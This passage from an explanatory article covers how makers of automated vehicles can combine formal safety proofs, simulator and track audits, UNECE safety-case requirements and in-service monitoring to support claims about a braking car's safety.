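A mixed policy can address both arguments. The team measures every listed assumption on the real vehicle and leaves most proven scenarios out of the main search. It tests along the edge of the proven region, because a slightly wrong assumption causes failures there first. These tests preferably use a simulator that does not share the proof's equations. The team also runs some random scenarios from the interior to look for assumptions nobody listed. If any of these tests fails, the team returns all scenarios that depend on the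 false assumption to the main search.

Some of the random runs should be on a track, because only physical runs give information about b. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up their scenario and another half-day for about 25 runs. At that pace, detecting a model as wrong as the one in Dietrich and colleagues' car-following experiment would take 355 runs, or about 14 half-days. Showing that b is at most one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs, or 1,200 half-days. Track audits can therefore expose a badly wrong model, but they are too slow to establish that failures are rare.

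### What a regulator would need

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to the same publisher's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

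According to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulations, the drafts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer that wanted proven scenarios to count as tested would therefore probably have to justify this in its safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The equivalent for a proof is a list of its assumptions.

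For the braking car, a convincing argument would include at least the following evidence:

- The exact property, set of scenarios and software version that the proof covers.
- Measurements of the weakest braking and slowest detection in the conditions where the car may drive, and a rule that keeps it out of other conditions.
- Matched simulator and track runs from the proven region, with every disagreement reported.
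- The number and results of audit runs there, listed separately from tests of the residual region.
- Monitoring in service that compares real braking and detection times with the assumed values, and a commitment to resume testing if they fall short.

Measurements of detection may be the hardest to obtain, because the perception software may come from another company that does not disclose how it works. Burgio and colleagues describe proofs that use specified assumptions and guarantees for each component, so that engineers can reason about the whole system without seeing inside its parts. Such a proof fails if any component breaks its guarantee. They recommend monitors that check the guarantees while the system runs, but note that standard monitors are not enough for perception software, because its outputs are uncertain.

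Even with this evidence, the manufacturer should report the scenarios as proved, with a stated number of audit runs, rather than as tested. The chip researchers similarly kept proofs and test results apart. Monitoring in service can supply far more data than track tests, but ordinary stops rarely use the full 6 m/s², so even millions of them may provide little evidence about the hard braking the proof depends on.
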